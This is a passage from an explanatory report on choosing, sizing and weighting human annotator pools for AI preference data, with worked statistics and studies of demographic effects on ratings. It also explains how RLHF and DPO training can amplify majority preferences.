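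Over-representing deaf annotators distorts the estimate of what applicants as a whole think, but a company can correct this by giving each deaf annotator's answers less weight. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts in the United States that deliberately included extra Black and Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the data to match national proportions. To find harms, the company can read the unweighted answers.

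It cannot do this for every group at once. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two disability statuses give 80 combinations, twice the number of people in the pool. Researchers who rebalanced ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, ran into the same problem and could adjust only one characteristic at a time.

Extra places don't guarantee influence either, since 33 people can also outvote seven. In some cases there should be no vote. Chasalow and Levy doubt that making decision-makers resemble the population effectively protects rights such as freedom from discrimination. If the law forbids marking someone down for being deaf, the company should forbid it in its instructions, whatever its annotators prefer.

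### What a provider could write down

The choice of population is one of the assumptions the provider has to formulate under Article 10(2)(d). *Datasheets for datasets*, a documentation template by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, contains suitable questions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote them: is the data set a sample, what is the larger set, is the sample representative of it, how did the makers verify this, and if it isn't representative, why not? They also recommend stating the purpose of the sample and whether it should mirror the population or cover its variety. The provider should write its answers before it recruits anyone, so that it can't choose a population to match the annotators it happens to have.

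Coyne advises developers to split a ranking into separate questions and choose a role for the annotators in each. The recruitment company's record might then contain the following:

- Purpose: the assistant assesses applications for warehouse jobs in Spain.
- Accuracy: recruiters and warehouse supervisors with at least three years' experience judge whether an assessment describes the candidate's skills correctly. The company chose them for their knowledge and does not claim that they represent anyone.
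- Fair treatment: people who applied for warehouse work in Spain in the past two years judge whether an assessment treats the candidate fairly. The company counts each person once and takes the proportions from its customers' records. It has raised the number of deaf applicants to seven because an earlier version marked them down for communication.
- Tone: annotators apply the company's style guide, and staff correct them.
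- Career breaks: management decided on legal advice that assessments will not mention them, so annotators do not vote on the matter.
- Known gaps: the annotators volunteered, and the records leave out people who were put off applying. The company will ask 20 such people to review a sample of assessments.

An inspector could dispute any line of this, for example by asking why two years of records are enough, but would find it much harder to dispute a bare statement that the data are representative. The record also has to be consistent with everything else the company publishes. According to the law firm's summary on Mondaq, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and public statements as well as its technical documentation. If the company's brochure also offers the assistant to hospitals in Portugal, a pool of Spanish warehouse applicants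 no longer matches the people customers will use it on.

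## How many annotators are enough, and what weighting can correct

Once the recruitment company has chosen warehouse applicants in Spain as its population, it has to decide how many of them to recruit. The Act gives no number. But if a representative pool is one that splits roughly as the whole population would, "sufficiently" has a natural statistical reading. The company can set how close the two splits must be and how likely the pool must be to come that close, then calculate how many annotators it needs.

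Take the two assessments that differ only in a warning about a career gap, and suppose 62% of all applicants prefer the version without it. If the company picks n applicants at random and asks each of them once, the pool's share will fall within this margin of the true share p in about 95 pools out of 100:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Annotators picked at random | Margin around 62% | Chance that a 5% group is absent | Chance that a 2% group is absent |
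|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | 13% | 45% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 0.6% | 13% |
| 400 | ±5 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 40 annotators, about one pool in 25 would have a majority for the warning. Whether 40 is enough depends on how evenly applicants split on the question. If they split 90 to 10, a pool of 40 will almost always match their majority, but if they split 55 to 45, about one pool in five will get it wrong. A company that keeps the percentage choosing each answer, as well as the majority's choice, needs a smaller margin of error because the size of the split then affects the reward.

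### More comparisons do not make a bigger sample

The company might object that its 40 annotators made 30,000 comparisons, which sounds like plenty. Those comparisons show very precisely what these 40 people prefer, but they add much less about the applicants the company never asked. The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out a correction for answers that come in clusters:

effective number of answers = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

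N is the total number of answers, m is the number from each annotator, and ρ measures how much more alike two answers from the same annotator are than two from different annotators. If ρ is 0, all 30,000 comparisons count as independent answers. That might be roughly true when annotators are checking for a misread certificate, because the answer depends little on who is checking. People have settled views on career breaks, so ρ would be higher. If it is 0.3, the 30,000 comparisons carry about as much information as one answer each from 133 people. More work from the same 40 annotators would hardly help, because the figure cannot exceed 40 / 0.3.

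Support for a claim about what people think therefore depends on the number of annotators, not the number of comparisons. About 20 workers made most of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and ten times as many comparisons from them would still reflect the views of the same people.

### Groups that chance leaves out

A random pool of 40 annotators has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. For deaf applicants, who make up 2%, the chance is 45%. The company would need 59 annotators to be 95% sure of including at least one member of the 5% group, and about 180 to be 95% sure of including at least five.

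Reserving two places for the group, in proportion to its size, avoids leaving its inclusion to chance, but estimating the split of opinion among its members to within 15 percentage points takes about 43 of them. A random pool would need around 860 people to include that many, so deliberately recruiting extra members of the group costs far less.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of people matters. In late 2023 they had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and score the answers. They matched their UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but some skew remained. Elsewhere, they aimed for similar numbers of participants from each region. Everyone took part in English, and the whole sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

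They then let a small group pick its favourite model and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Random groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model the wider population rated poorly. In the US sample, groups of 100 men picked models that suited the population as a whole less well than those picked by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people picked models that suited the whole population better than the mixed groups' choices but suited non-White participants less well, so a provider that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White pool.

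The winner also depended on where people lived. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and one of Mistral's ranked seven places higher in Africa. These models are long out of date, but the sampling problem is not specific to them. Even a perfect sample would not have produced a model that suited everybody. The most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time, when compared with at most three others.

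### How weighting works

If the company has too few people from a group, it can count their answers more heavily. The simplest method, post-stratification, divides annotators into groups and gives each person the weight

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and the pool has 80 annotators from the first and 20 from the second. Each member of the first group gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each member of the second gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Both groups now carry half the total, but half the result depends on 20 people, so chance plays a larger part. Kish's effective sample size expresses the loss:

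effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the 100 annotators are equivalent to 10,000 / 156.25 = 64 equally weighted ones. With 95 people from one group and five from the other, they would be equivalent to 19. The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, an assumption Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) point out in *balance*, a guide to Meta's survey-weighting software.

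Post-stratification on several traits at once requires knowing the size of every combination, such as women over 50 born abroad. Companies often know only the totals for each trait, which are enough for raking. Suppose 30% of applicants are women and 40% were born outside Spain, while the pool of 40 has 20 women and 20 men, with five of each born abroad. The company first multiplies women's weights by 0.6 and men's by 1.4 to match the applicants' sex ratio. It then multiplies the weights of people born in Spain by 0.8 and of those born abroad by 1.6. In this pool, both totals now match. Usually the second step changes the totals from the first, so the company repeats both steps until the weights stop changing.

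After raking, the 40 annotators give about as much precision as 31 equally weighted ones. Women born abroad carry 12% of the weight, but that figure comes from the raking calculation, not from data on their share of applicants. Their real share could be 4% or 20%, and raking would not reveal the error.

To use the weights in training, the company can multiply the loss for each comparison by them. The weight belongs to the person, though, so it has to be spread over that person's comparisons:

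loss = −(w / m) · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Without the division by m, an annotator who made 2,000 comparisons would count 20 times as much as an equally weighted one who made 100.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tried a cruder version, which copies the labels of under-represented annotators. They simulated a population split equally between two kinds of people, one quicker than the other to call a tweet offensive. When the annotator pool had too few of the quicker kind, the resulting model misjudged what share of people would object to a tweet. Copying the labels of that group largely fixed this. The models' accuracy at classifying tweets as offensive or not hardly differed between the balanced and unbalanced pools, so a provider that measures only accuracy could miss the skew. The skew matters for reward models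 because the reinforcement step uses the size of the gap between two scores as well as which score is higher.

The method did not help with hate speech across all tweets, probably because so few tweets had that label, though it showed some promise on the ambiguous ones. The simulation was also an easy test, because every difference between annotators came from the trait that the weights corrected. Eckman and colleagues note that it is hard to know which traits cause these differences in real annotation.

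### What weights cannot repair

If the second group has no members in the pool, its weight is 0.5 / 0, which is undefined, and no other number would help because there are no answers to multiply. Sarig and colleagues compare this to surveying only people in the United States to learn about North America, which leaves out Canadians however much the researcher knows about the respondents. The company could merge deaf applicants with other disabled applicants and increase the combined group's weight, but it would then be assuming that a wheelchair user reads a remark about "communication" as a deaf person would.

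Weights can be correct for every recorded trait and still leave the pool skewed. Weighting assumes that among people with the same recorded traits, the decision to take part is unrelated to the answer. There is little reason to trust this assumption for an opt-in panel, in which people sign up to do paid tasks online. Suppose that within every age band and sex, applicants who like the warning about career gaps are twice as likely to join. Then 45% of the pool would prefer the version without the warning, instead of 62%. The pool would still match the population on age and sex, so all the weights would equal 1. Recruiting 4,000 people this way instead of 40 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

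A large sample can still be biased. In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted from roughly 2.4 million replies that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Its mailing list favoured richer people, but Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to who replied, because voters who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return the form. Weighting by the usual demographic traits may not remove that kind of bias. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced it.

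Weighting to the wrong population can make a good pool worse. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI, avoids weighting to the general public because that would shift the sample towards people who don't use AI. If the recruitment company weighted its warehouse applicants to the Spanish census, women's share would rise from 30% to about half, and the pool would no longer match the people who apply for warehouse jobs.

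### Borrowing strength from other groups

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, makes better use of small groups. The company first fits a model that predicts each annotator's answer from recorded traits:

log-odds of preferring no warning = α + a(age) + a(sex) + a(birthplace)

The "multilevel" part treats the adjustments for the various age bands as draws from a common distribution centred on zero, and does the same for other traits. In effect, this pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. For a simple share, the pull is approximately

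estimate = λ × group's own share + (1 − λ) × overall share, where λ = n / (n + σ² / τ²)

n is the number of annotators from the group, σ² is the variance of answers within groups and τ² is the variance between groups. Say 60% of the pool prefers no warning, σ² is 0.24 and τ² is 0.01. If a group has two members and both prefer no warning, λ is 0.08 and the estimate is 63%. If it has 50 members who all agree, the estimate is 87%. The company then predicts an answer for every combination of traits and averages the predictions in proportion to the number of applicants in each.

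Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied this approach to comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 people in the US and UK. They combined it with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties, and adjusted the results to census data. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, about twice the figure for ethnicity or politics. One of Mistral's models came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over, so a sample of mostly young annotators would have ranked it too high.

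Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) relies on assumptions to make up for missing people. Petrova and colleagues' model adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss an opinion that only older Black Republicans share. The participants also came from the opt-in panel of Prolific, which employs the researchers, and a census adjustment cannot show whether people who join such a panel think like those who don't.

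The method is most misleading when a group is missing from the sample. With n = 0, λ is 0 and the estimate is the overall 60%. The company would have a figure for deaf applicants without having asked any of them, so an inspector should ask how many people each group's estimate is based on.

### What annotators get to choose between

Annotators see only a sample of the assessments the assistant could have written. If both assessments in a comparison contain the same warning, even a perfectly representative sample of applicants cannot show through their rankings that they object to it.

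*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper by researchers at Meta, shows how narrow a range of values language models' answers can express. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as a travel question, that the researchers had selected to express different values. Some answers were more secular and others more traditional; some stressed personal freedom and others economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

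Preference data usually come from sets of at most four answers. On average, sets produced in the standard way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. To test how this affects training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and replaced its annotators with a model that always picked the answer closest to a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Even these unanimous choices barely changed the trained models, because the sets so rarely included answers that reflected those values. This was true with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models.

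To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure for traditional answers from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on these sets beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. The same model judged both the training data and the results, and it agreed with hand labels only about 80–85% of the time. The exact win rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of answer sets is still large.

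Meta used this method for its Community Alignment data set, which holds 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Of the 3,603 annotators, 2,215 form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers don't call these subsets "representative" because they matched the YouGov samples on more traits. At least ten people ranked answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the data can see how people's preferences differ on the same prompt.

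The choice of prompts also affects the rankings. In PRISM, one model ranked high when people raised controversial subjects and low when they could talk about anything, while another did the opposite. If the recruitment company draws its test applications mostly from people with unbroken careers, its annotators will rarely get to express a view on career gaps. The company should include enough applications with gaps and have the assistant write assessments that differ in how they treat those gaps. These are design choices under Article 10(2)(a), and a record of who the annotators were would not cover them.

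### Simulated annotators

A company that cannot find deaf annotators might ask a language model to answer as one. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this kind of substitution with 23 openly available models and 43,402 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. For each text, they scored how closely a model's spread of ratings matched a demographic group's, from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

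When given no demographic profile, the models gave answers closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. In models trained to follow instructions, the kind a company would normally use, this lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The drop on offensiveness was largest for Black women, at 0.087.

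The models seem to have exaggerated the differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, real Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than annotators in general, but giving the models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were practically the same as everyone's, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models responded no better to profiles than smaller ones. Versions without instruction training moved closer to most groups' ratings when given profiles, but they started much further from the human ratings, and the improvement made up less than a fifth of the difference.

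The texts were in English, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models might do better. Rating a text is also a different task from choosing between two answers. But the errors were worst for some of the groups a company would be most likely to simulate.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that estimating a group's average judgment is easier than imitating its individual members, and favours asking a model directly for the group's view over role-play. This may be a better way to use a model because it could avoid some of the exaggeration, and an average might be all the company needs for a weighted vote. But it would lose the disagreement within the group, including the judgment of the one deaf applicant who notices a problem the others overlook.

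*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that profiles often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. It proposes using models where they predict people well and concentrating human annotation on the groups they predict worst, which gives those groups more of the work. A company can only find out where a model does worst by comparing its answers with people's answers, so the recruitment company would have to hire some deaf applicants before it could justify simulating any.

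## How far annotators' backgrounds change their ratings

Recruiting more deaf applicants, or giving their answers more weight, changes the result only if they rank assessments differently from everyone else. Whether groups differ depends a good deal on what they are judging. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns offensive text or unsafe chatbot replies, so it applies only indirectly to people comparing assessments of job candidates in Spain.

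### Beliefs and racist posts

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 American MTurk workers how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were inoffensive posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords. The workers also answered questions about their identity and seven attitudes. One of the attitudes, which the researchers call racist beliefs, covers denying that racial inequality exists and resenting minorities.

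Black workers gave the prejudiced posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white workers gave them 3.59. This is a fairly small effect, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings) of 0.30. Beliefs mattered much more than race. Workers with more racist beliefs rated the posts as less offensive, and the correlation of −0.51 means that these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between workers' average ratings of these posts. Political leaning accounts for 14%. Race accounts for only about 1% when d is converted to the same scale, or 2% if the study had included as many Black workers as white ones.

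The second study was closer to ordinary annotation work. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive and less racist, but neither race nor political leaning was significantly associated with these ratings.

Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but their first study found no significant difference (d = 0.14). This is weak evidence that the groups agree, because only about 83 of the workers were Black, so the true gap could be as large as the one for the prejudiced posts. In the second study, conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The researchers suggest including annotators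 who speak the dialect or who understand that it isn't offensive in itself. A company that selected annotators only by race could miss both kinds of annotator.

### Unsafe chatbot replies

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. Everyone judged every conversation, so differences between the groups' ratings cannot come from differences in what they read. The researchers then dropped 19 people for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same rating. This removed six of the 29 Black annotators and none of the 22 Latino ones, so even a check on effort can change the ethnic make-up of a pool.

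The remaining 104 annotators marked a conversation as unsafe in 33% of their ratings. Safety experts had also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the annotators' majority rating on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. A company that replaced its specialists with a cross-section of the public could therefore end up with a more permissive model, even if ratings did not differ between ethnic groups.

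Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined these ratings with ratings that people in the US and India gave to 990 more conversations. In their opening example, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. With so few people, the true gap could be from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers chose this conversation from 1,340 as an illustration, so the gap is probably not typical.

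Homan and colleagues also looked for intersecting effects, in which a combination of traits goes with ratings that the separate traits would not predict. Suppose women call conversations unsafe 5 percentage points more often than men do, and South Asian annotators 5 points more often than others. If the effects add up, South Asian women will be about 10 points above men from other groups. A gap of 20 points would mean the effects intersect. The researchers report strong intersecting effects among South Asian and East Asian women, groups whose shares raking could get wrong. They also report a distinctive effect of education among Indigenous annotators, but the data included only ten, so a few people's habits could explain it.

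### Differences between countries

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety data sets that record annotators' demographic traits and countries. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified. The researchers sorted the countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which shows how traditional or secular a society is and how much it values self-expression over economic and physical security. The zones are not strictly geographical; "Latin America", for example, includes the Philippines.

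For ratings on a scale, their statistical model has this form:

rating = overall average + group effects + annotator's strictness + item's severity + remainder

Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model without group effects improved its fit significantly in six of the eight data sets, but on average reduced the unexplained variation in annotators' strictness by only 5.25%. Adding cultural zones instead reduced it by 5.08%. Zones also improved predictions in six data sets even when the model already included demographic traits.

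These percentages are shares of the differences in strictness between annotators, not of all the variation in ratings. If differences in strictness made up 30% of the total variation, demographic traits would account for about 1.6% of the total. The traits in these data sets don't explain most of the difference between a strict annotator and a lenient one.

The group effects in this model also measure only whether a group is stricter overall. A group that is stricter about jokes on religion and more relaxed about swearing could show no effect. Saakyan and colleagues looked at individual items and estimated that roughly 10% were culturally sensitive, meaning that a group of annotators without enough cultural variety would probably label them safe, although people from some cultural backgrounds would consider them unsafe. A small average effect can thus coexist with large differences on a minority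 of items, which are the ones a company would need to find when examining its data for bias.

### Statistical significance and the size of an effect

A significant group effect is one that chance alone would rarely produce. It can still be tiny. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men rate how harmful a reply is on a scale from 0 to 100. Women average 52 and men 48, and the standard deviation within each sex is 20. The standard error of the gap is

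20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.9

The gap of four points is more than four times its standard error. If women and men really gave the same ratings on average, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 studies. But the share of the variation that sex explains is

variance between the groups / total variance = 2² / (2² + 20²) ≈ 1%

A woman picked at random would give a higher rating than a man picked at random only about 56% of the time. If the study had only 20 people of each sex but the same averages, sex would still explain 1% of the variation in ratings, but the gap would no longer be statistically significant. Significance depends heavily on sample size, so a long list of significant effects may mean only that the researchers had a lot of data.

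It doesn't follow that the pool's make-up is unimportant. The share of variance explained shows how well a trait predicts one person's rating, whereas a developer trains on many people's ratings together. In a large pool, individual differences mostly cancel out, but the effect of a skew remains:

shift in the pool's average = (group's share of the pool − its share of the population) × gap between the group and everyone else

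If the population is half women, an all-male pool will rate this reply about 48 on average instead of 50, however many men the company recruits. A company that labels replies harmful at 50 or above would therefore mislabel it. A two-point shift would not change the label of a reply that averages 80.

A trait can explain a modest share of the variance in ratings even when the gap between groups is very large. The 34-point gap between Black and White annotators over the lynching tree accounts for only about 12% of the variation in their answers, yet most of one group called the reply unsafe and most of the other did not.

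### Studies that find little

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned language models to predict how individual annotators would perceive a text. Adding the annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on their own annotations did so by a relatively large margin. This fits what Sap and colleagues found about beliefs, since two women of the same age, race and education can disagree completely about free speech, and their past ratings will reflect that.

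The result is a good reason not to guess one person's opinion from a demographic profile, but it is weaker evidence about the balance of a pool. In the example above, telling a model each person's sex would also hardly improve its predictions, but an all-male pool would still be two points off. The four traits leave out country, religion and politics. Orlikowski and colleagues used them because every data set in the study recorded them, and acknowledge that other traits might matter.

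In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found very similar answers across groups in a different kind of task. They asked 550 people, mostly in the US and UK, to choose the better course of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is afraid of layoffs should admit this to the team. One option in each dilemma expressed a trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, and the other went against it. They collected about 23,000 answers to 2,262 dilemmas.

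Men chose the empathetic option 43% of the time and women 41%, while American and English participants both chose it 42% of the time. Leaving aside a very small group who gave their gender as "other", the largest gap for any trait was six points, between people aged 18 to 34 (47%) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%). Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups. The age gap would have been statistically significant if every answer had come from a different person, but each person gave about 42 answers on average, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the number of answers suggests.

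The averages could also hide larger differences. If women choose the empathetic option 70% of the time in one dilemma and 30% in another, and men do the reverse, both sexes average 50%. Each dilemma received only ten answers, which is too few to rule this out. The researchers also made the option expressing the trait the better choice in some dilemmas and the worse one in others, which pushes every group's average towards the middle. The study is still reasonable evidence that, in these two countries, no recorded group consistently favours much more empathetic or impulsive advice than the others.

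### When disagreement does not come from values

People often disagreed about these dilemmas even though their groups hardly differed on average. This disagreement may reflect personal values, but annotators also misread answers, interpret vague instructions differently and give ratings when they have no opinion. Aroyo and colleagues write that even with about a hundred ratings per conversation, more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from annotators' errors and the effects of poor task design.

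Asking the same person again can help distinguish settled views from unsettled ones, because a settled view should produce roughly the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which somebody had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion. For example, one annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, and only one looked like a genuine view still taking shape. The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgment and looked only at inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't describe annotation in general.

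A prompt's wording can also change its rating. In PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

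Repeating questions does not show whether annotators interpret them the same way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent and still disagree. If older people tend towards one interpretation and younger people towards the other, the company will see what looks like a difference in values between age groups. Clearer instructions might remove the difference, while recruiting more older people would only shift the overall ratings towards their interpretation.

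Careless answers usually have the opposite effect and hide real differences. In the earlier example, 80% of people who had once been out of work for a long time preferred the assessment without the warning, compared with 40% of the others. If 30% of each group click at random, the company will see 71% and 43%, a gap of 28 points instead of 40. A company that finds no difference between groups should therefore check the quality of the answers before concluding that the groups agree.

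Removing inconsistent annotators might seem to solve this, but the filter with which Ghafouri and colleagues changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm did not rely on repeated questions. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same annotator's ratings

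The more consistent half of the annotators gave higher harm ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ in severity, so an annotator who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one can appear less consistent than one who condemns everything to do with privacy. Filtering for consistency may therefore remove discerning annotators as well as careless ones, which would help explain why those who remain are stricter.

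The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts produce the 18.6%, and with only five annotators per draw, some verdicts could change by chance. The figure therefore does not show that nearly a fifth of the original labels were wrong.

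Among 97 annotators, ethnicity, sex, age, education, income and political views explained almost none of the differences in how consistently they answered. A company therefore has no good reason to treat a group's unusual ratings as carelessness, or to expect a demographically balanced pool to contain fewer people who answer without an opinion.

### Where a pool's make-up is likely to matter

The evidence that annotators' backgrounds change their ratings is strongest for judgments of harm, especially close calls and content that refers to a group's own history. But differences also appear on content that isn't about the group. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, and the difference was almost as large after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related items. A company that checked for differences between men and women only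 on content about gender could miss most of them.

For political questions, political opinion is the obvious trait to balance. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, it predicted ratings of prejudiced posts much better than race did. But companies can't simply ask about it on a recruitment form, because EU law gives data on political opinions special protection.

An annotator's religion probably affects judgments about blasphemy, sexuality or family life, but the evidence is indirect. The cultural zones that Saakyan and colleagues used partly reflect how traditional or secular a society is. Sap and colleagues found that people with more traditional values rated swearing as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Neither result isolates the effect of religion, so a company that trains a model to discuss such subjects would have to measure that effect.

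Annotators' familiarity with a dialect and their attitudes towards it are likely to affect their ratings more than their ethnicity does. Suppose a warehouse applicant from Colombia uses expressions that are normal there but unusual in Spain. An annotator who knows the expressions may prefer an assessment that ignores them, while another may prefer one that criticises the applicant's Spanish. The recruitment company needs annotators who know the dialects its applicants speak, and annotators' birthplaces would be only a rough guide to that.

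The mix of annotators should matter least for factual and coding questions, such as whether a program returns the correct total. This is based more on reasoning than on measurement, because the studies of group differences above dealt mainly with offensiveness, safety and personal advice. It also applies only to the parts of an answer that can be right or wrong. If two programs both work but one comes with a longer explanation, beginners may well prefer that one while experienced programmers prefer the other.

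## What happens to disagreement when rankings are combined

Even if a company's annotators match the population on every trait that affects ratings, its model may reflect only some annotators' preferences. Training combines many people's choices into one set of scores, then uses those scores to shape one model's behaviour, and a minority's preferences can lose influence at both steps.

### How training can erase a 30% minority

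Suppose the recruitment company's assistant can write two assessments of a candidate with a career gap: A, which leaves the gap out, and B, which warns the employer about it. In a perfectly representative pool, 70% of annotators choose A nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose B nine times in ten. A therefore wins this share of the comparisons:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model reproduces this rate by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66. The model that the reinforcement step aims for then has these odds:

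odds of A against B = odds in the starting model × e^(reward gap / β)

If the penalty strength β is 0.1 and the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model writes A about 760 times as often as B. DPO has the same solution. The table shows the odds for three splits and the three values of β that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

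| Annotators who lean towards A and towards B | A's share of comparisons | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.5 | Odds at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 66% | 760 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 60% and 40% | 58% | 25 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 51% and 49% | 50.8% | 1.4 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |

At β = 1, the model produces A and B in the same proportions as the annotators chose them. With a weaker penalty, it produces the majority's choice more often than the annotators chose it.

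It also exaggerates any skew in the pool. In the earlier example with three pools, 46% of the recruiters' votes and 54% of the public's went to the assessment without the warning. At β = 0.1, a model trained on the recruiters' choices would leave the warning out 17% of the time and one trained on the public's choices 83% of the time, which widens the gap from eight points to 66.

These figures assume that training runs to its end point and that only two answers are possible. Developers usually stop earlier, and a real model can word an assessment in many ways, so the ratio in practice is unlikely to be exactly 760 to 1.

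### What each way of combining choices discards

Majority voting makes the problem worse. If five annotators drawn at random label each pair and the company keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 78% of the pairs instead of 66%. The reward gap rises from 0.66 to 1.27, and at β = 0.1 the odds rise from 760 to 1 to more than 300,000 to 1. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined this kind of voting in HateXplain, a data set in which three annotators labelled each social media post. Models trained on the majority label were overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where annotators' values differed. The paper's suggestion that reward models may have the same fault is only a hypothesis, since it tested one boundary in one data set with one family of models.

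With one annotator per pair, as in most of the InstructGPT data, the overall split of 66 to 34 is still visible, but no single record shows that anyone would have disagreed. Adding a few more labels per pair gives limited help, because a two-to-one split among three annotators could mean that one of them holds different values or misread the text.

A single reward function discards who disagreed and how much they cared. It would give A the same lead of 0.66 if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose A 66% of the time. Almost nobody would mind the result then, whereas in the example 30% of annotators get the assessment they dislike nearly every time.

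### A reward model as a voting rule

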